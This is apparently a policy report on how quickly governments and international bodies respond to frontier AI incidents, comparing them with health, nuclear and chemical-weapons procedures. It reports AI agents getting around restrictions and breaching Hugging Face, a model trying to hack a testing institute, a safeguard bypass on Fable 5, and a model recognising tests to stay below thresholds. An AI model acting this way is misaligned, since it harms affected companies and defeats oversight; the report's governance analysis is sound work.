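The administration describes a more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon declined to discuss details, so outsiders have had to rely on descriptions from Anthropic and the administration.

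In the water-utility example, the director may use the standing power only after an AI institute has confirmed the finding. Nothing public shows that CAISI or any other institute confirmed Amazon's finding before the order. Waiting for a 14-day test would have kept a possibly dangerous model on sale during that time, but without one, the government and Anthropic had to settle the technical question after the shutdown, while customers went without the model.

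#### Lifting the controls

The government took much longer to lift the controls than to impose them. White House adviser David Sacks soon said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as quickly as possible. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable.

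Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell it quickly about serious ways around their safeguards.

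#### The reaction abroad

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the British government had no part in the decision to withdraw it. At the G7 summit, which opened three days after the order, Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

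Some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the cutoff another wake-up call. Kerry argues that Washington treated its allies as adversaries and so gave them a reason to build their own models. He would prefer that the United States review leading models with the G7 and the network of AI institutes. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the order as harmful to other countries' commercial interests.

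The order also drew criticism at home. On 14 June, more than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that it took the strongest tools away from people defending computer systems while China's abilities were advancing. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law with a clear and fair procedure. It argued that recalling models over findings this narrow would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

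### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the next day it notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the delay came before OpenAI made that connection. One of its teams had seen agents getting around restrictions in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that activity meant.

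#### First responses in Washington, London and Brussels

On 22 July, within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said the breach showed why the US body that tests frontier models needed adequate resources. A White House official agreed that the body could use more but said hiring was difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*).

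By 23 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed two bills. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that takes risky actions its developer did not intend. The other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Neither bill gave officials new authority that summer.

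The National (2026) could not establish whether the White House or the agencies responsible for cybersecurity were notified before the public was, and the FBI declined its request for comment. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement cannot have mentioned OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not yet know of OpenAI's role.

That week, Britain's AISI disclosed that a model it was examining had tried to hack the institute's test systems but caused no damage (Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*). On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

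The European Commission said the next day that both developers had briefed it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. The statement came 15 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and two days before the AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 39 days after the disclosure. The EU had set the enforcement date long before the breach, so the breach had more influence on the content of the requests than on when the office could send them.

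#### Measures by the company and the White House

OpenAI could act sooner than any government because it controlled the models. When it disclosed its role, it had already begun tightening controls on its research systems, even though this slowed its work. By 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, according to an update to OpenAI (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a training pause and new security rules on 18 August. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and outside investigators published theirs the same day.

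The White House could have responded in the framework for testing frontier models that it was already completing. It went through the final version with companies in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI had disclosed its role. That version contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Officials may have thought it was too late to add one, or they may not have wanted one.

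Alabama took legal action while the federal government was still considering its options. The state's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to late-August headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026).

#### The UN and the G7

Secretary-General António Guterres called for coordinated international action on AI risks on 16 September, 62 days after the disclosure, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026). The UN's scientific panel published its brief on AI agents on 21 September. On 23 September, 69 days after the disclosure, the Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The White House announced the incident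 channel with China on 25 September. The G7's digital ministers did not meet until 20 October, 96 days after the disclosure.

Hugging Face had contained the breach before it told the public, so these bodies were too late to help with that. They could still have tried to prevent another one. More than two months after the disclosure, governments had no common definition of an AI incident and no shared way to report one. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries needed both, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

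### The three responses in days

The table measures time from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, Amazon's call to US officials about Fable 5 on 11 June, and Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. If a body is not known to have met about an event, the table gives its next planned meeting on AI or, for the Fable 5 order, the G7 leaders' summit. "By" means there may have been an earlier meeting or statement.

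| Event | Institution | First meeting | First public statement | First measure | Did the event prompt the meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | US government | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 56, executive order | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | FSB | Day 8 | By day 10 | None known | No, members were in Washington for the spring meetings |
| Mythos Preview | European Commission | By day 34 | By day 34 | None known | Yes |
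| Mythos Preview | G7 | Day 52 | Day 71, on frontier AI and finance | None known | No |
| Mythos Preview | UN | Day 90 | None known | None known | No |
| Fable 5 | US government | Day 1 | By day 2 | Day 1, export control order | Yes |
| Fable 5 | G7 | Day 4 | No joint statement on the order known | None known | No |
| Fable 5 | UN | Day 25 | None known | None known | No |
| Hugging Face | US government | By day 7, briefing | Day 6 | No federal measure known | Yes |
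| Hugging Face | European Commission | By day 15 | Day 15 | Day 39, requests for information | Yes |
| Hugging Face | UN | Day 69 | By day 62, Secretary-General's call for action | None known | Partly |
| Hugging Face | G7 | Day 96 | Day 96, on frontier AI safety | None known | No |

The G7's waits of 52, 4 and 96 days depended mostly on its meeting calendar and had little to do with how serious the events were, so on their own they are a misleading measure of how quickly it reacts. The 4-day wait in June followed a disputed finding and was short because the leaders' summit happened to be days away. The 96-day wait followed the July event, the only one of the three in which a model had broken into another company.

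The Security Council meeting is harder to classify. The choice of speakers suggests that the breach helped shape it, but France might have held a meeting on AI that week even without the breach, since world leaders come to New York then anyway.

The US government and the Commission reacted to the events themselves, and both have officials who can contact a developer without first consulting other countries. Only the United States stopped people from using a model, and it used an existing power over a company on its territory. The FSB had the fastest response of any international body, at eight days, but its meeting was used to exchange information and adopted no measures.

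Three cases are too few to estimate how long any of these institutions usually takes. The starting dates are also not equivalent. Officials knew about Mythos Preview before 7 April, Amazon may have had its results for some time before it called the White House, and the breach of Hugging Face began a week before the disclosure. Counted from the start of the breach on 9 July, the Security Council met after 76 days instead of 69.

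The table also covers only widely publicized events. Governments may have dealt with other findings privately and faster, or missed some altogether. The table would also omit any confidential calls between officials, so some first meetings may have taken place earlier than the public dates.

The dates also do not show whether a faster response would have prevented any harm. No major attack is known to have resulted from the 41-day delay between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the news of the FSB's briefing. If Anthropic's account is correct, the one-day response to Fable 5 removed a danger that other models also posed.

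All three events involved hacking by closed models from American companies. A finding about biological weapons would need different experts, and many of the defences would take longer to build than a software fix. If the model were Chinese and had open weights, the United States could not get it withdrawn by writing to the developer.

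## What makes some international bodies fast in other fields

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over swine flu seven days after the United States reported its first cases. In 2014, under the same rules, it took 138 days to declare one for Ebola. These rules, like those for nuclear accidents and chemical weapons, set deadlines in hours or require immediate action. In all three fields, governments agreed on the procedure before the emergency and limited the resulting action to a warning, a notification or an inspection.

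### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, the procedure usually starts when a government assesses an outbreak. Countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Officials ask whether the effects on public health are serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

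WHO can follow up a press report or a tip from a doctor without waiting for a government. The government concerned then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO can pass the information to other countries.

WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is an international emergency. If the government concerned disagrees, the two have 48 hours to agree. Either way, the Director-General consults a committee of experts, who can meet by video. The government may present its case to them but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee only advises, and member states do not vote. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

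After a declaration, the Director-General recommends measures such as screening travellers. These lapse after three months unless WHO extends them, and governments are free to ignore them. Even so, *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014) describes WHO's declarations and recommendations as authoritative reference points in practice.

| Outbreak | First report | Committee first met | Emergency declared | Days from report to declaration |
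|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 (swine flu) | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

The swine flu count rises to 13 days if it starts on 12 April, when Mexico confirmed an outbreak of respiratory illness that nobody had yet linked to the new virus.

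In the Ebola case, 136 of the 138 days passed before the committee met. Only the Director-General can convene it, so the procedure stalls if that person hesitates. Internal documents made public in 2015 show that senior WHO officials feared a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. A backlash over WHO's handling of swine flu had also led to several restrictions on its authority, according to E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. That experience may have made its leaders more cautious.

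WHO picked up a public report of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, and asked China for details the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, but the International Health Regulations set no penalty for a late answer. WHO's emergency committee, which could recommend only a full emergency or none, was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, partly because few cases had appeared outside China. WHO waited another week before declaring an emergency. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein analysed 101 committee statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria for declaring an emergency.

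Governments have since amended the regulations, and the changes came into force on 19 September 2025, about 44 months after the United States proposed a first set. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in several countries, but do not shorten the deadlines for notifying WHO or answering its questions. Governments rejected a proposal for an early alert below the emergency level, an option the divided committee of January 2020 might have agreed on.

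The amendments bind every party that doesn't reject them in time, which avoids the wait for nearly 200 ratifications. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the latest set, seven of them because they needed approval from their parliaments first.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on reporting such accidents. It came into force on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

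The negotiators could build on guidelines the agency had published in 1985, and government experts drafted the treaty in less than four weeks. It also needed the consent of only three states to come into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the day it was adopted (United Nations, 1986). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature.

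The nuclear treaty requires a government to notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected "forthwith" when an accident could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The government has to report what happened, when and where, and then promptly supply further details, such as the likely cause. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, and the government itself judges whether the accident could endanger another country.

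The most serious test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's operator, TEPCO, told the Japanese government within an hour of the earthquake, as the law required, and the IAEA was in contact with Japanese officials the same day. But fuller information came slowly. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo within a week. Japan took 32 days to raise the accident to the highest level on the international severity scale. TEPCO did not acknowledge until May that the fuel in three reactors had melted, and it admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

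The IAEA could do little to correct this picture because it did not yet have a mandate to assess an accident or forecast its course. Its members gave it that role six months later.

### Chemical weapons inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect any site in another member country. Two parts of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set the deadlines for these "challenge inspections".

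| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| OPCW's director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Director-general notifies the country concerned | At least 12 hours before inspectors land |
| Country takes inspectors to the site | 36 hours after they land |
| Both sides agree on the site's boundary | 72 hours after reaching the site, or the country's own proposal applies |
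| Country gives inspectors access | 108 hours after they land |

The inspection itself can last 84 hours. The whole visit takes at most 192 hours, or eight days, from the inspectors' arrival to their preliminary findings, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

The Executive Council has 41 members, and an inspection goes ahead unless at least three quarters of them, or 31, vote to stop it. A member that abstains, misses the meeting or has no instructions from its capital therefore helps the inspection proceed. Greengarden (2020) calculates in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that support from 11 members is enough to protect a request. Preparations start before the Council meets, and its discussions are not allowed to delay them, so the decision adds no time.

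*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes an expert workshop that rehearsed a challenge inspection using an invented country. The request arrived at 7:45 in the morning, and the Council met at one o'clock but lacked the votes to stop the inspection. Transport was a bigger problem, because the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors and the only two airlines with daily flights had ten free seats each.

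Under this rule, the 81-day body from the water-utility example would replace its 15-day wait for a meeting and 30 days of talks with a 12-hour period for objections. Its response time would fall to 6 + 0 + 0.5 + 30 = 36.5 days, including the 30 days governments need to issue national orders.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker gives several reasons why a government might hesitate, including that it may have to reveal how it learned of a suspected weapons programme and that the accused country may demand an inspection in return. Governments also disagree about whether a country must first exhaust all consultations. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must, while the EU reads the treaty as only encouraging consultations. Greengarden adds that a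 country with something to hide could obstruct the inspectors.

Governments have turned to improvised missions instead. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the OPCW sent a fact-finding team within five days, but security risks kept the team out of the town until almost a week after it arrived. A challenge inspection would have faced similar dangers. Some practical arrangements are also missing. For example, as of May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use.

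The unused procedure may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can count inspections that were unnecessary because a government obeyed the treaty.

### What researchers have found about speed

Formal rules explain only part of the difference between fast and slow organisations. In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, Hardt (2013) used interviews with fifty ambassadors at four regional organisations to study how quickly those organisations set up peace operations. She found that much of the difference in speed depended on informal relations among the diplomats. Diplomats who know and trust each other can find out privately what their colleagues' governments will accept, which leaves less to settle in the meeting. Her 2014 book, *Time to React*, develops this into an argument about each organisation's culture. The Global Observatory notes that some of the responses she examined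 took a year or more.

Interviews are good at revealing such habits, but ambassadors may overestimate how much their own friendships matter. If Hardt is right, regular contact between AI officials could save time even when it produces no agreement. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, had such contacts before Mythos Preview appeared.

Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, measured an earlier stage, the time a civil war takes to reach the Council's agenda. Some wars reached it within days, others took decades, and some never did. Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a statistical method that can include conflicts that had not reached the agenda when the data end. They found that the interests of the five permanent members affected how soon the Council took up a conflict, but so did the conflict's severity and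 the interests of the ten elected members.

An issue can reach the Council's agenda without leading to a decision. *Selective attention*, a study of the Council from 1989 to 2019, found that the Council was more likely to discuss conflicts over which its members' interests diverged. Disagreement between the United States and China may therefore be more likely to prevent a resolution on AI than a meeting about it.

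*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* proposes measuring how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on a response and carry it out, and tests this approach on the Ebola outbreak. The approach also accounts for how precise and binding the response is. Otherwise, a same-day G7 statement would look faster than a Security Council resolution that took 17 days but bound every UN member.

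International bodies that act fast can also overstep legal limits. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) describes how the Security Council, WHO and the EU stretched their authority during crises and infringed on the rights of those they governed. His book *Emergency powers of international organizations* examines what happens to such powers afterwards, using six case studies. WHO kept many of the powers it had claimed during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, because governments wrote them into the health regulations, but governments restricted its authority after swine flu. He attributes such differences largely to how convincingly each side argues about whether the powers were proportionate.

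In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an "emergency trap", arguing that emergency powers make it easier for an organisation to treat further problems as emergencies. Six case studies cannot show how often this happens, but the risk is relevant to AI because a new frontier model appears every few weeks.

### Which features would work for AI

Suppose an international body learns on day 14 of a 30-day testing window before a model's release that testers have found a dangerous capability. At WHO's swine flu pace, it would issue a warning on day 21, nine days before the release. At the Covid-19 pace, the warning would come two weeks after the release, and at the Ebola pace, 122 days after, about when open-weight models would typically have caught up.

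A mandate agreed in advance would work for AI much as it does for health. The obstacle is political, since governments often accept such rules only after a disaster. By early December 2026, almost as much time had passed since Hugging Face disclosed its breach as had passed between Chernobyl and the adoption of the nuclear treaty, but no comparable AI agreement is known. The breach did far less damage, which may explain some of the difference.

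A defined trigger is harder to transfer to AI. WHO's four questions are mostly about what an outbreak does, so they also cover new diseases. Questions about what a model can do would similarly stay useful longer than a threshold for training computation. But it is harder for countries to agree that a model has crossed a danger threshold than that an outbreak has crossed a border. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was, although both knew about the tests.

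The largest difference is that outsiders can learn of an outbreak when patients visit hospitals, or of a nuclear accident when radiation reaches detectors in other countries, but a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company. WHO's practice of following up unofficial reports would therefore work better after a release than before one. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported their finding two days after Fable 5 came out.

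An international duty on governments to report would achieve little before a release unless national law also required companies to report. TEPCO's first report to the Japanese government came quickly because Japanese law required it. But TEPCO later kept silent about the meltdowns, which shows that a company can meet the first deadline and still withhold the most important conclusion.

The chemical treaty offers a partial answer to companies' worries about secrecy. A country may cover sensitive equipment and allow samples to be tested only for listed chemicals. AI testers could likewise report whether a model can carry out a particular attack without revealing its weights or how it works. The 84 hours allowed for a chemical inspection would be enough for short automated tests but too short for many long simulated attacks. The United States might also refuse to admit inspectors, since its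 law implementing the chemical treaty lets the president block an inspection on national security grounds.

Letting one named official decide could work for AI if governments trusted that person to act against the wishes of the United States or China. WHO's Director-General has this freedom partly because governments don't have to follow WHO's recommendations. An AI official with similar powers could warn governments and advise them to protect water utilities, but could not order a developer to hold back a model.

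Letting action go ahead by default would suit inspections and warnings better than bans. An unnecessary inspection takes some of a company's time and exposes a little confidential information, while an unnecessary ban can leave customers without a model they rely on, as the order against Fable 5 did for 19 days. The chemical treaty applies this default only to fact-finding, and even then no government has been willing to make the first request.

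## Proposals for closing the gap

International bodies could act sooner, developers could release models later, or small groups of states could handle emergencies while universal bodies write lasting rules. An international body would save the most time if governments gave it authority in advance, but some may refuse. The delays developers have offered so far are short and voluntary.

### Days saved by faster institutions

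The table applies five proposals to the hypothetical body that needs 81 days to get water companies to take their control systems off the public internet.

| Proposal | Notice | Meeting | Decision | Taking effect | Total | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 81 | – |
| Text drafted in advance | 6 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 56 | 25 |
| Small technical body decides | 6 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 37 | 44 |
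| Trigger backed by national law | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 73 |
| Shared reporting | 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Rehearsed plan | 6 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 61 | 20 |

The shorter times are assumptions. The last row, for example, is based on practice cutting the time delegates need to get instructions from 15 days to 5, and the time governments need to issue national orders from 30 days to 20. If testers confirm a finding on day 14 of a 30-day testing window, 16 days remain, so only the trigger would take effect before the release.

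### Agreements and triggers prepared in advance

Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, argues that global AI governance may progress only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. It therefore wants governments to draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes that possible. It bases this proposal on the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of greenhouse gases. A complete US-led draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it.

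Drafting a text in advance saves time because governments can settle its scope and wording without the pressure of an emergency. They can also support a draft without agreeing to be bound by it. That makes drafting easier, but Chatham House would leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. These subjects are the most likely to hold up talks in a crisis, so it may be optimistic to expect the talks to shrink from 30 days to 5.

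Chatham House proposes national emergency powers that would start automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data or temporarily restrict a system, and courts could review their actions.

The hard part is defining which AI incidents need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for this and applies them to ten cases. It calls for immediate escalation, even without proof of harm, if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights leave the developer's control, or if the developer loses control of the model itself.

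Five cases qualified for international coordination and two for a lower level of alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither, although help with such weapons is an automatic trigger. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger fails when nobody has the data it requires or when no definition covers the harm.

Their criteria apply to events during a model's use, so a trigger based on test results would need its own definition. The trigger might apply if two AI institutes get the model to complete a specified simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. To avoid a dispute like the one over Fable 5, the definition could also require that no model already on the market can do the same. But a model that recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did, might stay below the threshold.

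### Authority for a small technical body

AI institutes are well placed to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, since some already test unreleased models. Chatham House proposes giving them formal roles in a crisis and setting up rapid-response teams, starting with institutes in allied countries that already share intelligence. Specialists could then act on a result without first explaining it to dozens of delegations.

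The main objection is that specialists would be making a political decision. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases under a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary judgements. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

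One compromise is to let the institutes confirm a finding and issue warnings, while elected governments decide on restrictions. This saves less time if a government has no power to act on the warning. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). A country in that position might have to pass a law first, which could take much longer than the 30 days in the example.

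### A common definition and shared reporting

At the Security Council in September 2026, the companies supported Yoshua Bengio's call for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to exchange warnings, Xinhua reported. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the records of each step an AI agent takes.

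In the water-utility example, shared reporting saves only four days because the testers already tell their government promptly. It could save far more when a company says nothing. In the RubyGems case, a report within 15 days of the first activity would have reached governments at least 88 days before outside researchers published their account.

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks governments should handle AI nationally where they can and use the UN for problems that cross borders. She gives incident monitoring as an example (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

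A shared channel doesn't help if its members disagree about what to put into it. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, found that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent and that detection came too late. Gomez and colleagues add that current laws mostly assess incidents one at a time and so miss harm that builds up. They point to EU rules that require financial companies to count computer failures together if they share a cause. A similar rule for AI might have led OpenAI to connect its agents' behaviour in May with the security problem its leaders dealt with on 5 July, before the breach of Hugging Face began.

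Fuller reports could also help attackers, because an agent trace that helps a defender understand an attack could help someone else repeat it. Altman's secure channels would limit that risk, but they would leave the public and most researchers dependent on the companies' own accounts.

### Rehearsed emergency plans

The US research organisation RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior national security officials who must recommend a US response to a crisis involving frontier AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, has published a proposal for a national plan that sets out in advance who decides whether to restrict access to a model, roll back a service or isolate affected systems.

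Chinese authorities also list AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in their emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

Plans can give a false sense of readiness. The Future Society found that the capacity to respond to serious AI incidents existed "on paper only". An exercise can cheaply reveal gaps, such as nobody knowing which official may call a developer at night. A national exercise will not show how foreign governments would behave, so the 20 days in the table depend on several countries practising together. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments and developers make systems secure by design,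 which could prevent some emergencies.

### Slower releases

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, arguing that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was the breach of Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal how advanced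 AI might go wrong, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to study the problem directly.

His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In the 14-day testing schedule used earlier, evaluators who already have access and working tools could skip the first 5 days and confirm a finding on day 9.

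*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic also took two smaller steps. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it does what its developers intend), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

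#### How much time the delays would gain

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Delay |
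|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

Lifland's figures are medians. The six-week delay gains only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, although he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the gain. A 14-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies again to each new AI model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's forecasting model, so their rough agreement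 is weak evidence that either is right.

These figures describe when AI might reach a general level of ability. They do not show how much longer a government would have to act on a particular finding. A delay before pretraining does not give testers more time, because they have no model to examine yet. The 14-day wait would give them just enough time to confirm a finding before Anthropic used the model for further research, but it would not stop the company from releasing the model.

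If a law applied the 90-day wait to releases as well, testers would confirm a finding on day 14 and the body that takes 81 days would finish on day 95, five days too late. With a text drafted in advance, it would finish on day 70. A longer wait and a shorter procedure could therefore work together even where either would fail alone. However, once every developer observed the same wait, new models would arrive as often as before, so keeping rules up to date would be no easier.

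#### Objections to the pacing plan

Some critics think Anthropic is offering far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland welcomes the wait as practice but believes making the risks very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement.

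*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. A lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough for a wait of weeks, but not for the years that Lifland wants.

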